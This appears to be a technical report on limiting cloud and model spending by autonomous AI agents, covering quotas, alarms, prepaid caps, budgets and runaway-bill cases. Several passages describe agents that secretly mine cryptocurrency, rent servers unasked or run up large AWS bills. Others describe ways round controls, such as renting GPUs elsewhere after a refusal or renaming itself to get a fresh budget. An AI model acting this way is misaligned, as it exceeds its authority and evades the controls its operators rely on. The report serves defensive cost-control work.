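A quota of 0 never produces a utilization alarm, because there can be no usage and the ratio can't be calculated. But if an agent in a new AWS account with a GPU quota of 0 tries to launch a GPU machine, the refused request shows what it is trying to do. A utilization alarm would also miss an agent that asks for four 96-vCPU machines and no fewer under a quota of 256 vCPUs. The request needs 384 vCPUs, so AWS refuses it and usage stays at 0%. Only a count of refused requests would reveal the attempt.

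Google Cloud has a metric that counts quota-exceeded errors, and its example alert fires when the count is above zero for one minute. Google says these errors mean the customer needs a higher quota or a service that sends fewer requests. They may also mean that an agent has misjudged the job. Google says similar metrics for Spanner, its database service, can take up to 150 seconds to appear, but the delay for GPU quotas may be different.

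The usage figures that AWS lists for EC2 don't include requests refused for exceeding a quota. A customer could instead count VcpuLimitExceeded errors in CloudTrail, AWS's log of API requests, which also records who sent each request. If an agent has its own credentials, an administrator could then distinguish its refused requests from those of a production service.

A refused launch costs nothing, so an alarm on refusals can warn the company before any money is lost. But an agent that looks up its quota and fills it exactly will never be refused. The alarm can also be noisy, since one agent in a retry loop can produce hundreds of refusals. Coop had a similar problem with rate limits and excluded read-only requests from its alerts, because exceeding the limits on those requests leads to retries rather than outages.

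### What an automatic response could safely do

Microsoft suggests that an Azure quota alert can trigger a program that requests more quota. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* is more cautious. It allows automated requests for critical workloads but warns that they need careful testing because they could create "a growth feedback loop".

A safer response is to remove the agent's permission to launch machines. An engineer can restore it in a minute, so a false alarm causes only a delay. The program could remove the permission immediately, at least for GPUs, while it notifies someone.

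The machines already running would still cost money. If nobody replies within 30 minutes, the program could stop the ones the agent launched, provided it can identify them from a record the agent can't edit. Stopping a machine can lose unsaved work, and a GPU machine may not restart during a shortage, so this suits a test account but is risky where production services depend on the agent's machines. The program shouldn't delete anything without a person's approval.

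The company also has to test the response, because AWS says CloudWatch doesn't check whether an alarm's action works. An engineer can test it cheaply by lowering the threshold and launching one small machine. If the program works and takes 40 minutes in all, the weekend loss on the two B200 machines falls from about $12,479 to $132.

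## GPU clouds and compute marketplaces outside the three providers

A provider's quotas, permissions and usage alarms cover only accounts at that provider. If AWS refuses the agent's request for four GPU machines and the agent rents GPUs from another provider, usage in the AWS account stays at 0% and no AWS alarm fires. The bill comes from a supplier that the administrator may not know the company uses. The agent needs a key for that supplier or a way to pay before it can rent there.

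Some suppliers advertise to customers who have just hit a quota limit. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, writes on its blog that getting one at a large provider takes "a quota request and an availability lottery". An agent searching the web for help with an AWS quota error could easily find posts like this.

### Three kinds of supplier

Specialized GPU clouds rent out machines much as AWS does but concentrate on GPUs. Lambda customers must add a credit card before they can launch anything, according to the company's *Managing billing*. Crusoe, another specialized cloud, has quotas, but a higher quota isn't always enough to get a GPU. Its *GPU Quota vs Capacity* explains that several GPU types, including the H100 SXM and B200, require a contract that reserves the hardware and sets the price. Crusoe passes support tickets about these GPUs to its sales team, so an agent couldn't get them by filling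 in a form.

Marketplaces sell time on machines that belong to other people. Vast.ai's *Billing* says each host sets its own price, so the cost of the same GPU varies from machine to machine. Runpod is partly a marketplace, since it connects customers with data centers that have spare capacity, according to Stripe, which handles its payments.

Serverless GPU services run a customer's code without requiring the customer to start or stop a machine. On Runpod's serverless service, a worker stays active for five seconds by default after it finishes a request and then shuts down, so a forgotten job stops costing money soon after it ends. Runpod recommends execution timeouts to stop runaway jobs. Modal, another serverless supplier, limits the number of GPUs a customer can use at once. CostBench's *Modal Free Plan 2026* (2026), a third-party guide, puts the free plan's limit at ten.

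The table shows the terms in the suppliers' documentation. A supplier with a "none found" entry may still have a limit or check that it doesn't publish.

| Supplier and date | Starting limit | How the limit rises | Payment and identity checks | Billing | Cap on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, July 2026 | None found | None found | Credit card, $10 test charge, supported countries only | Weekly invoice | None found |
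| Crusoe, undated | GPU quota, size not found | Support ticket, or sales contract for some GPUs | None found | None found | None found |
| Vast.ai, June 2026 | None found | None found | Card or cryptocurrency payment | Prepaid | The balance, unless a card is saved |
| Runpod, September 2026 | $80 an hour | Account history or support request | Card, or identity check before a first cryptocurrency payment | Prepaid | The balance, unless auto-pay is on |
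| Modal, August–September 2026 | 10 GPUs at once | Paid plan | None found | After use | Monthly budget |

Runpod sets its starting limit in dollars per hour. Its *Billing overview* says the limit protects customers from misconfigured workloads and runaway processes, and that it covers everything in the account. An agent therefore can't double its allowance by using both ordinary and serverless machines, as it could with two separate quotas at AWS. Unlike a vCPU quota, a limit in dollars becomes stricter when prices rise, because the same $80 rents fewer GPUs.

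In September 2025, the cloud company Vultr limited both the number and the cost of the machines on each account. Customers who wanted a higher limit had to describe what they would use the extra capacity for.

Modal customers can raise their GPU limit by paying for a bigger plan. According to Modal, the Team plan costs $250 a month plus computing charges and allows 50 GPUs at once. An agent that could upgrade to this plan would raise its limit fivefold without anyone at Modal reviewing its reasons.

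The payment checks mainly establish that the customer can pay. Lambda's test charge shows that a card is valid, but not that its owner wants an agent to rent GPUs with it. Once an engineer has passed these checks for a company's account, an agent with the account's key may not have to.

### A prepaid balance as a cap in dollars

With a prepaid account, the customer buys credit and the supplier deducts charges from it. If the balance is B dollars, the machines cost c dollars an hour and automatic top-up is off, the machines run for

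B ÷ c hours

and the loss is about B, however long it takes anybody to notice. An agent that forgets its machines on Friday evening can lose only the balance by Monday, while under a quota the loss grows all weekend.

The loss can slightly exceed the balance. Runpod bills every five minutes, and an account spending $80 an hour accrues $6.67 in that time. Storage also costs money after the machines stop. Genesis Cloud, another prepaid supplier, keeps charging for stopped machines and their disks after the balance reaches zero.

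Vast.ai's cap depends on whether the customer has saved a card. The company stops machines when the balance reaches zero but continues to bill for storage. It lets accounts with a history of use go into debt for a grace period, whose length depends on their average daily spending, before it deletes their data. If there is a card on file, Vast.ai charges it for the debt, so turning off automatic top-up doesn't by itself limit the loss to the balance.

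Running out of credit can also destroy work. Runpod then deletes any machine that doesn't have a network volume (separate storage that remains after the machine is deleted), and the customer can't recover the data. Runpod therefore recommends turning on either low-balance emails, which leave the cap in place, or auto-pay (automatic top-up), which removes it.

With auto-pay on, Runpod charges the customer's card whenever the balance falls to a chosen threshold, at most once an hour. If an agent's machines cost the full $80 an hour and each top-up is $100, auto-pay can keep them running indefinitely. They would cost $5,040 from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, and $57,600 over a 30-day month. Without auto-pay, an initial balance of $100 would run out after 75 minutes.

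A small top-up still limits an expensive job. With a threshold of $10 and a top-up of $25, the balance after a top-up would be $35, which pays for 26 minutes at $80 an hour. The machines would stop before Runpod could charge the card again. The next $25 wouldn't be enough to start the same machines, because Runpod requires an hour's credit for a new machine, but the agent could still rent something cheaper.

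If the card stops working, so does the top-up. Runpod turns auto-pay off after the tenth failed charge.

Runpod doesn't refund credit, so if an agent with access to the company card deposits $5,000 by mistake, the company can't get it back, even if the agent never starts a machine. Vast.ai says it can usually refund unspent credit bought by card.

Suppliers can also cap spending without requiring payment in advance. Modal's *Budgets* describes a monthly limit for a whole workspace, which a team shares, and smaller limits for environments within it. A company could set a limit of $50 for the workspace and $30 for the agent's environment. Only the workspace's owners and managers can change these limits, and the highest limit they can set depends on how much the workspace has already paid. The environment's limit covers computing but not some other charges, such as storage, so the workspace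 limit is the better guide to the largest possible bill.

AWS is introducing something similar for a limited number of customers. It describes a monthly spend limit that pauses a project and stops its resources when usage reaches the limit.

### The same job with a quota of zero and a balance of $100

Suppose the agent tries to run its fine-tuning job on 32 A100s, the number in its original four machines. A new AWS account has a quota of zero for P instances, so AWS refuses the launch, and the job gets no GPU-hours and costs nothing.

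The agent then turns to a Runpod account with a balance of $100 and no auto-pay. An undated Runpod page lists an A100 with 80 GB of memory at $1.19 an hour and an H100 at $1.99, both on its cheaper "community" tier. The table uses these prices for illustration and leaves out storage.

| GPUs | AWS quota needed | Cost per hour at Runpod | Time until $100 runs out | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
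| 8 A100s | 96 vCPUs | $9.52 | 10.5 hours | 84 |
| 8 H100s | 192 vCPUs | $15.92 | 6.3 hours | 50 |
| 32 A100s | 384 vCPUs | $38.08 | 2.6 hours | 84 |

The figure of 192 vCPUs for eight H100s is based on AWS's count of 384 for two such machines. At Runpod, the balance is the binding limit in all three cases, because none of them reaches the spending limit of $80 an hour. The number of GPU-hours available is the balance divided by the hourly price of one GPU, so using more GPUs only spends the money faster. On Runpod's "secure" tier, where an A100 costs $1.64 an hour, the balance would pay for 61 GPU-hours.

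Some jobs need more than 84 GPU-hours. Running four eight-GPU machines for ten hours takes 320 GPU-hours, which would cost about $381. With $100, the agent would get about a quarter of the way through before the machines stopped, and it could lose everything it hadn't saved to a network volume. Someone would then have to decide whether to pay for the rest.

In an AWS account with a P quota of 256 vCPUs, the agent could run 16 A100s. They would reach 84 GPU-hours in five and a quarter hours and keep running until somebody stopped them.

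In this example, switching suppliers costs the company at most a little over $100, assuming the agent can't add credit. The risk is larger if the account tops up automatically or is billed later. Lambda's *Billing* says that Lambda charges for machines while they run, even if nobody is using them, and invoices weekly for the previous week. A customer can check costs sooner on Lambda's usage page, but a free credit balance doesn't reflect recent use until the weekly billing cycle ends.

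### What an agent needs before it can switch

Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, says a coding agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token (a key that lets a program use the account) before it can deploy software to a cloud. To rent GPUs outside the three providers, the agent also needs network access to the supplier. The supplier must have access to the training data, which may mean sending company data to a supplier the company hasn't approved.

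An agent can easily find out which suppliers exist. Nous Research publishes instructions for its Hermes agent on renting GPUs from Lambda, and lists Modal, Runpod and Vast.ai as alternatives. But the setup still requires an account, a payment method, an API key and an SSH key for logging in to the machine.

An agent is most likely to be able to rent GPUs outside the three providers if its company already uses another supplier. An engineer may have saved that supplier's key in a file on the laptop where the agent works. If the account also has a saved payment card, the agent may need nothing else. An agent on a locked-down machine with only an AWS role and no connection to outside suppliers can't rent GPUs this way.

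New payment services can provide some of what agents lack. In April 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe introduced a system that lets an agent open a Cloudflare account, buy services and receive an API token. The user must already be signed in to Stripe and must accept Cloudflare's terms. The agent never gets the card number, and by default it can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

The default cap of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, so an agent that used ten could spend $1,000 a month. Banna says in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that customers can now set a different cap for each provider. Stripe says the program has more than 60 providers and gives hosting, databases and AI as examples of what they sell, but doesn't mention GPU rental.

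A funded cryptocurrency wallet could replace both the account and the key. Tempo, whose network processes such payments, lists Modal's GPU computing among the services an agent can buy with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. The agent pays for each use and, as with a prepaid account, can lose no more than the wallet holds, provided it can't refill the wallet.

A company can let its agent make small purchases while keeping control over when it gets more money. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* recommends keeping the wallet's credentials, and the power to create or expand a payment session, outside the software that runs the agent. A person approves a spending limit in advance, which the agent cannot exceed. Without this separation, an agent that ran out of money could authorize more.

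### Documented cases

No published case seems to show an agent renting GPUs from another supplier after a large provider refused it quota. In the nearest case, reported in MEXC's *Cause for Concern* (2026), an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, rented an ordinary server in early 2026, installed a new "child" bot on it and bought the bot access to an AI model. According to the report, the agent paid in bitcoin from its own wallet.

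The evidence for this comes mostly from Alby (2026), a company that makes bitcoin wallets and so benefits from the publicity. An AI wrote the original report, although MEXC says the company that sold the model access confirmed the purchase. MEXC also says no human knew what was happening, while Alby calls it an experiment. The case is reasonable evidence that an agent with a funded wallet can rent a machine, but much weaker evidence that it would do so against its user's wishes.

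A second incident did involve unauthorized behavior. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba caught an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency during training. The agent was presumably using the team's own hardware rather than another supplier's, so it would not have needed a payment method or an outside account.

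## How much an agent could spend within default quotas

The most an agent can spend within its quotas depends on which machines it picks, because AWS charges 16 times as much per vCPU for some machines as for others. In a new AWS account, the ceiling is a few dollars a day in each region. In an account with enough GPU quota for one large machine, the ceiling can exceed $100,000 a month.

### Working out the ceiling

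Suppose a quota allows Q vCPUs for one instance family in one region. Each machine type i in the family has vᵢ vCPUs and costs pᵢ dollars an hour in that region, and the agent runs nᵢ machines of that type, where nᵢ is a whole number. The highest hourly cost under the quota is

M = the largest possible Σ nᵢ × pᵢ, as long as Σ nᵢ × vᵢ ≤ Q

where Σ means the total over all the machine types in the family. If the machines run for t hours, the ceiling for the account is

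S = t × Σ M

This second total covers the account's quotas for every instance family in every region, both On-Demand and Spot, in EC2 and any other service that rents out machines. The simpler formula Q × p × t assumes that every vCPU costs the same.

An agent has to rent whole machines, so one type of machine may not fill a quota. AWS's p6-b300.48xlarge, which has eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, takes 192 vCPUs. It cost $142.42 an hour in Northern Virginia in May 2026, according to *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price*, a page on the price-comparison site Holori. A P quota of 256 vCPUs has room for one of these machines, and the agent could use the remaining 64 vCPUs for four p5.4xlarge machines, which have 16 vCPUs and one H100 each. If each of those costs an eighth of the price of the eight-H100 machine, or $6.88, then M is $169.94 an hour. The quicker method of multiplying the B300 machine's price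 per vCPU by 256 gives $189.89, which is 12% too high.

A quota doesn't limit running time (t), so the tables below show the cost of an hour, a day and 30 days (720 hours). Price-comparison sites often show slightly higher monthly totals because they count 730 hours.

### A new AWS account

By default, a new AWS account can use 5 On-Demand and 5 Spot vCPUs for Standard machines in each region, enough for one four-vCPU machine of each kind. The table again assumes a price of $0.20 an hour for an m5.xlarge. ec2db's *c7i.48xlarge* lists a 192-vCPU Standard machine at $8.69 an hour in Northern Virginia, or $0.18 for every four vCPUs. The table applies the On-Demand price to Spot machines too, though they usually cost less.

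| New AWS account | Hour | Day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region, On-Demand only | $0.20 | $4.80 | $144 |
| One region, On-Demand and Spot | $0.40 | $9.60 | $288 |
| Ten regions, On-Demand and Spot | $4 | $96 | $2,880 |

An agent could spend more than these totals. The Standard quota also covers machines with extra memory or disks, which cost more per vCPU, and the fifth vCPU in each quota could run a very small machine for a few cents an hour. If the agent found a four-vCPU type at three times the assumed price, the total for ten regions would be $12 an hour, or $8,640 over 30 days.

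### Azure subscriptions with 20 and 350 cores

Azure's default total quota for a region is no larger than its quota for one machine family, so an agent trying to spend as much as possible would fill the regional total with the most expensive machines the family quotas allow.

The table assumes prices of $0.05 per core per hour for ordinary machines and $1 per core per hour for GPU machines, rather than using Azure's list prices. At the GPU rate, a 96-core machine with eight GPUs would cost $96 an hour. The totals are proportional to the assumed prices.

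| Azure subscription, one region | Hour | Day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-you-go, 20 ordinary cores | $1 | $24 | $720 |
| Pay-as-you-go, 20 GPU cores | $20 | $480 | $14,400 |
| Enterprise, 350 ordinary cores | $17.50 | $420 | $12,600 |
| Enterprise, three 96-core GPU machines and 62 ordinary cores | $291.10 | $6,986 | $209,592 |

The GPU rows are less certain than the others, because a subscription may have less GPU quota than the table assumes or may lack access to some machine types. The second row also requires GPU machines small enough to fit within 20 cores.

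A pay-as-you-go customer could lose more than the main quota alone would allow. The subscription also has 20 Spot cores and, if it uses Foundry's older projects, at least 24 cores there. With the main quota, that makes 64 cores in one region. Running them for 30 days would cost up to $2,304 at the price for ordinary machines, more than three times the figure in the first row.

A similar calculation for Google Cloud has to start from the quotas of a particular project, because Google doesn't publish general defaults.

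### What 192 P-family vCPUs can cost

AWS gives the example of exchanging two p4d.24xlarge machines for one p6-b200.48xlarge, which fits within a P quota of 192 vCPUs. The exchange cuts the number of GPUs from 16 to eight and makes the bill four to five times as large. The table compares other ways of using 192 vCPUs.

| Machines | Quota | Hour | Day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One p6-b300.48xlarge (8 B300s) | P | $142.42 | $3,418 | $102,540 |
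| One p6-b200.48xlarge (8 B200s) | P | $113.93 | $2,734 | $82,032 |
| One p5en.48xlarge (8 H200s) | P | $63.30 | $1,519 | $45,573 |
| One p5.48xlarge (8 H100s) | P | $55.04 | $1,321 | $39,629 |
| Two p4d.24xlarge (16 A100s) | P | $23.68 | $568 | $17,050 |
| One g7e.48xlarge (GPUs) | G and VT | $33.14 | $795 | $23,864 |
| One f2.48xlarge | F | $15.84 | $380 | $11,405 |
| One c7i.48xlarge | Standard | $8.69 | $209 | $6,259 |

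The prices are On-Demand rates in Northern Virginia, except that the f2 price is for Oregon and the p4d prices are July 2026 Capacity Block rates. The B200, H100 and H200 prices come from Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price* and its pages on the p5.48xlarge and p5en.48xlarge, all updated between February and April 2026. The g7e price comes from CloudPrice's *p6-b300.48xlarge* and the f2 price from Cloudchipr's *p6-b300.48xlarge*.

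An account with 192 P vCPUs in one region could therefore spend at most about $102,500 over 30 days. An administrator who approved the quota for two A100 machines might have expected a sixth of that. Using smaller machines can also change the total. At the assumed $6.88 an hour each, twelve p5.4xlarge machines would use the same 192 vCPUs and cost $82.56 an hour, 50% more than one p5.48xlarge, because they have twelve H100s instead of eight.

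An agent's spending ceiling can change while the quota stays the same. In June 2025, AWS cut the On-Demand price of P5 machines by 44% and P4d machines by 33%, according to *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025). A p5.48xlarge costs $55.04 at 2026 prices, which implies an earlier price of about $98. New machines can raise the ceiling again. The B300 machine, which arrived in November 2025, uses the same quota as the B200 machine but costs 25% more per vCPU at 2026 prices.

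Prices also vary by region. CloudPrice's *p6-b200.48xlarge* gives a range of $113.93 to $174.32 an hour for the B200 machine. In the most expensive region, the machine would cost $125,508 over 30 days, more than the B300 machine would in Northern Virginia.

An old account can allow much higher spending, even if nobody planned it. The P quota of 804 vCPUs that Cloudsoft found in 2019 would now allow four B300 machines, which together cost $570 an hour, or about $410,000 over 30 days.

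### More regions, Spot quotas and new accounts

A P quota of 192 vCPUs in one region does not let an agent launch P instances in other regions, where the default quota is 0. If the company obtained the same quota in every region, the agent could choose the most expensive machine in each.

Outside AWS's US government regions, an agent could run one B300 machine in each of five regions and one B200 machine in each of two more. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Seoul)* (2026) lists B300 machines in Oregon, Northern Virginia, Seoul and one government region. On August 28, AWS (2026) added Hyderabad and São Paulo. Ohio and Mumbai are not on these lists but had B200 machines in June, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Mumbai)* (2026).

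| 192 P vCPUs in each region | Hour | Day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region, B300 | $142 | $3,418 | $102,540 |
| Five regions, B300 | $712 | $17,090 | $512,698 |
| Seven regions, B300 or B200 | $940 | $22,559 | $676,761 |

The calculation uses Northern Virginia prices for every region, so the totals would be higher if the other regions charge more. Including regions that offer only older P machines would also raise the totals.

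A separate Spot quota of 192 P vCPUs would let the agent run another large machine in each region. In March 2026, a B200 machine cost $23.10 an hour on Spot, about a fifth of its On-Demand price, according to Vantage's *p6-b200.48xlarge*. Running one alongside the B300 machine would double the number of vCPUs in a region but raise the hourly cost there by 16%. Spot prices change with demand, so the increase could be larger.

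New accounts can matter more than Spot because each one has its own quotas in every region. If an agent could open nine more AWS accounts like the new one, its ceiling across ten regions would rise from $96 to $960 a day. None of the new accounts would have GPU quota by default, so the agent would mostly get many small machines.

The same approach could cost far more with Azure Enterprise subscriptions, which start with 350 cores in each region. An agent that filled one subscription's default quota in ten regions with non-GPU machines would spend $4,200 a day at the assumed price. With ten subscriptions, it would spend $42,000 a day, or $1.26 million over 30 days.

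AWS also limits the number of accounts in an organization. Since August 2026, customers logged in to the organization's management account can see this limit in Service Quotas, instead of having to ask AWS's staff (AWS, 2026). An agent working in that account could look up how many more accounts it may create, so the permission to create accounts deserves as much care as the permission to raise a GPU quota.

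### How capacity and payment checks lower these totals

The large GPU totals are upper bounds that an agent would have trouble reaching. When the B300 machines launched, AWS offered them through Capacity Blocks and Savings Plans, which are commitments to spend a fixed amount. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025) told customers who wanted to reserve them on demand to contact their account manager, which an agent can't do by running a command. The availability of B200 machines is also somewhat uncertain, because in June 2026 CloudPrice showed no price for them in Northern Virginia, although AWS listed the region as having them.

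If neither machine were available on demand, the most expensive use of 192 P vCPUs would be the twelve p5.4xlarge machines, and the 30-day ceiling would fall from $102,540 to about $59,400 at their assumed price. The seven-region total is even less realistic because it requires an available machine in every region at once for a month.

Spot totals are unlikely to last that long either. According to Microsoft, Azure can take back a Spot machine whenever it needs the capacity for regular customers, and gives the machine 30 seconds to detect this and shut down. Azure also keeps Spot capacity in a separate pool, which can be empty while regular machines are available.

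Payment and identity checks matter most for new accounts. If an agent opened ten AWS accounts in an afternoon, some would probably fail these checks or start with less than the default quota. An established company has already passed the checks, and AWS bills On-Demand machines after they run, so the company might owe the money before a payment check stopped the machines.

The totals for small ordinary machines are the easiest to reach because those machines are seldom scarce. An agent could plausibly spend $2,880 in a new AWS account by leaving machines running in ten regions for a month. It could also plausibly spend $12,600 in one Azure Enterprise region if nobody is watching the subscription.

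### Spending that instance quotas don't count

An agent can spend money without using any vCPU quota, and these costs come on top of the ceilings above.

**Managed machine-learning services.** AWS's SageMaker rents out machines under its own quotas. Holori's *ml.p5.48xlarge* lists a SageMaker machine with 192 vCPUs and eight GPUs at $63.30 an hour, 15% more than the p5.48xlarge costs in EC2. If a company has quota in both services, an agent can use both in full. The formula covers this case if the administrator includes SageMaker.

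A software license can raise the price of a machine without increasing the number of vCPUs it uses. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* explains that the hourly price includes the operating system. AWS also sells machines that come with Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program, or with commercial Linux from SUSE or Red Hat. For a strict ceiling, pᵢ has to be the price with the most expensive software the agent could select.

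**Purchase commitments.** A Savings Plan commits the customer to spend a fixed amount per hour for one or three years in return for a discount. It uses no vCPUs, so vCPU quotas don't limit it. Holori lists a three-year plan for the B300 machine at $61.52 an hour with no upfront payment. An agent that bought one would commit the company to $1.62 million over the three years, even if the company never ran the machine. The hourly price is less than half the On-Demand price, so an agent trying to save money could think it a good deal.

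Capacity Blocks, which have their own quotas, are another such commitment. The most expensive unit AWS sells this way may be a group of machines with 72 B200 chips in Dallas, priced at $761.90 an hour in August 2026, or $18,286 a day.

**Hosted models.** An agent that calls a language model through Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, doesn't launch any machines in the customer's account. The bill depends on how many text tokens the model reads and writes. beSharp's *Your AWS Bill Is Not an Observability Tool* describes a Bedrock bill that appeared to jump from about $140 to over $56,000 overnight, despite a $100 budget alarm.

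### Checking Sysdig's calculation of $46,080 a day

Bedrock has quotas for tokens per minute, and the security company Sysdig has used one to calculate the most that stolen credentials could cost a victim per day. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who stole cloud credentials to sell access to language models. Their script tested the credentials on ten AI services and looked for quotas. For its calculation, Sysdig assumed that the attackers would use Anthropic's Claude 2 as fast as AWS allowed.

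Suppose the quota is T tokens a minute in each of R regions, an input token costs a, an output token costs b, and a share s of all the tokens are output. The daily cost is

D = 1,440 × R × T × ((1 − s) × a + s × b)

Brucato calculates a cost of $46,080 a day for using 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, at $8 per million input tokens and $24 per million output tokens. He uses the average price of $16, which assumes that half the tokens are output.

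The arithmetic is right, but he is wrong to call the result the worst case, because output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens. The same article includes the log of a request with 16 input tokens and 300 output tokens. If the attackers had sent only requests like that one, the daily cost would have been 45% higher.

| Tokens used | Average price per million | One region, per day | Four regions, per day |
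|---|---|---|---|
| All input | $8 | $5,760 | $23,040 |
| Half input, half output | $16 | $11,520 | $46,080 |
| 16 input for every 300 output | $23.19 | $16,697 | $66,787 |
| All output | $24 | $17,280 | $69,120 |

A coding agent would probably be nearer the top of the table than the bottom, because it often sends the model a long history of its work and gets a short reply. It could still use up the quota with five requests a minute if each included 100,000 tokens of history.

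The region count could also be higher or lower. Brucato lists seven regions where Bedrock was available at the time but multiplies by four, presumably because the others didn't offer the model. He counts only one model, but if the company had enabled several with separate quotas, the attackers could have used them all.

Even at $46,080, the ceiling was more than 13 times the daily cost of the B300 machine. A new customer's GPU quota on AWS is 0, but the initial token quota was 500,000 a minute. The customer first had to request access to a model. Brucato says AWS usually granted this quickly, and he calls the step a speed bump for attackers.

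Like a vCPU quota, a token quota doesn't fix the price. In a later report, Sysdig estimated that newer models, such as Claude 3 Opus, could cost two to three times as much, and MSSP Alert cites a Sysdig figure of up to $100,000 a day. By contrast, Ergo, which Amazon introduced in December 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, would cost $5,760 a day with the same quota, regions and even mix of input and output tokens as in Brucato's example. AWS may set a different quota for Ergo, and the 2024 quota for Claude 2 is too old to give a current ceiling for any model. An administrator has to look up the applied quota for each model the agent can use.

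### Budgets in dollars for model use

On December 1, 2026, AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which limits use in dollars instead of tokens. A company can choose which models each team can use and set a budget for each user, group or application. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the budget is "enforced before a request ever gets to the model", according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*.

An attacker spending $32 a minute, the rate Brucato calculated, would exhaust a $500 monthly budget in less than 16 minutes. The token quota alone would let the same attacker continue all month and spend $1.38 million. An agent that switched to a more expensive model would reach its budget sooner, but a token quota would still allow it the same number of tokens, at a higher total cost.

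The company still has to set up the control correctly, because a budget can either send an alert or stop further spending, according to Goldstuck. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) also describes blocking as an option for administrators when a limit is reached. Most customers can't use the control yet because it is in gated preview, according to CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026).

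Before this, companies had to build their own limits. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* says AWS had no built-in spending cap for individual users, and describes a program that removes a user's access after their budget runs out. One version uses billing data and reacts after about an hour. At $32 a minute, spending would reach $1,920 in that hour. The other version reads the log of model requests and reacts in close to real time, but costs about $15.50 a month to run, compared with $3.50 for the first.

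Cloudflare has offered a similar control since June 2026, when it added budgets to its AI Gateway. The gateway passes a company's requests to model providers and adds up the cost. Cloudflare (2026) says a budget can cover a day, a week or a month. Once the budget is spent, the gateway blocks further requests by default, but a company can have them sent to another model instead.

These limits aren't exact. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* explains that the gateway records the cost of a request only after the request finishes, so several requests sent at once can exceed the budget. If the budget is B, m requests are in progress when spending reaches it, and none of them costs more than c, the total is at most about

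B + m × c

For example, an agent with 200 requests in progress at $0.50 each could overspend by $100. That is small compared with a day's spending under a token quota, but an agent with a $100 budget could end up spending twice that.

An agent might also be able to get a new budget by changing its name. Cloudflare can give each agent its own budget based on an identifier, such as "agent_42", that the customer's software attaches to each request. Because every new identifier gets a separate budget, an agent that writes its own requests could call itself "agent_43" and get a new one. A budget tied to the user's login is safer because Cloudflare adds that identifier itself. A customer can also set one budget for all its agents together.

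When the budget runs out, Cloudflare returns error code 429, which many services also use for throttling. An agent that checks only the code may keep retrying until the budget resets, then resume spending.

A gateway can count only the requests that pass through it. If the agent also has a key from the model provider, it can send requests directly to the model and bypass the budget. A budget for model use also would not affect the four GPU machines, which the agent launches through EC2. They can keep running after the gateway starts blocking the agent's requests to its model, and the agent may then be unable to shut them down.

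## Runaway cloud bills and whether quotas limited them

The largest well-documented bill from an agent that launched its own cloud machines is $6,531.30, for about a day on AWS in May 2026. That is 68 times the most a new AWS account could spend per day on ordinary machines in ten regions under default quotas. Either the account had much higher quotas, or much of the money went on things that vCPU quotas don't cover.

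It also seems to be the only such case that outsiders can check in any detail. Most other runaway bills from 2025 and 2026 came from calls to hosted models, which don't require launching a machine, and many began with a stolen key. The table includes three cases without an actual bill because they show what quotas count.

| Case | Cause | Service | Duration | Bill | Quota, and whether it was reached | What ended it |
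|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan, May 2026 | Agent error | EC2, load balancers, Lambda | About a day | $6,531, cut to $1,894 | EC2 vCPUs; not reported | Operator shut down the agent |
| Alibaba training servers, reported December 2025 | Agent mined cryptocurrency unasked | GPUs already running | Intermittent | Not reported | GPU quota; no new use to count | Not reported |
| Amazon author matching, reported July 2026 | Human error | Claude Sonnet | Five months | $1.8 million | Not reported | Not reported |
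| Student's fine-tuning job, undated | Human error | Model tuning on Google Cloud | About four hours | £11,550, cut to £2,888 | Not reported | Apparently the end of the job |
| Developers in Mexico, February 2026 | Stolen key | Gemini API | Two days | $82,314 | Gemini API quotas; not reported | Developers deleted the key |
| Three-person agency, reported July 2026 | Stolen key | Claude on Bedrock | One day | $14,000 | Bedrock token quotas; not reported | Not reported |
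| Mining campaign, from November 2025 | Stolen credentials | EC2 and Fargate | Not reported | Not reported | EC2 Spot and On-Demand; used up | Not reported |
| AMBERSQUID mining operation, 2023 | Attackers | Amplify, SageMaker, Fargate and others | Not reported | $2,244 a day, simulated | A separate quota for each service; not reported | Not reported |

None of the reports of actual bills gives the quota in force, so readers can only infer from the size and type of the spending whether a quota limited the loss.

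### The agent that scanned a hobby network

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the May case first-hand. DN42 is a network where hobbyists practice with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. On May 9, an agent asked DN42's administrators for an account to build an index of the network. It wrote that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, and that its AWS key would expire the following week.

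InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the operator had restricted the agent's use of code repositories but had given it full access to AWS. The agent chose five m8g.12xlarge machines with 48 vCPUs each, plus load balancers and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand). It applied its setup template repeatedly, which created duplicates of everything. People on the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card.

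AWS's published default quota of 5 vCPUs would have blocked even one of these 48-vCPU machines. The account's applied quota must therefore have been at least 48 vCPUs, and at least 240 if all five ran at the same time.

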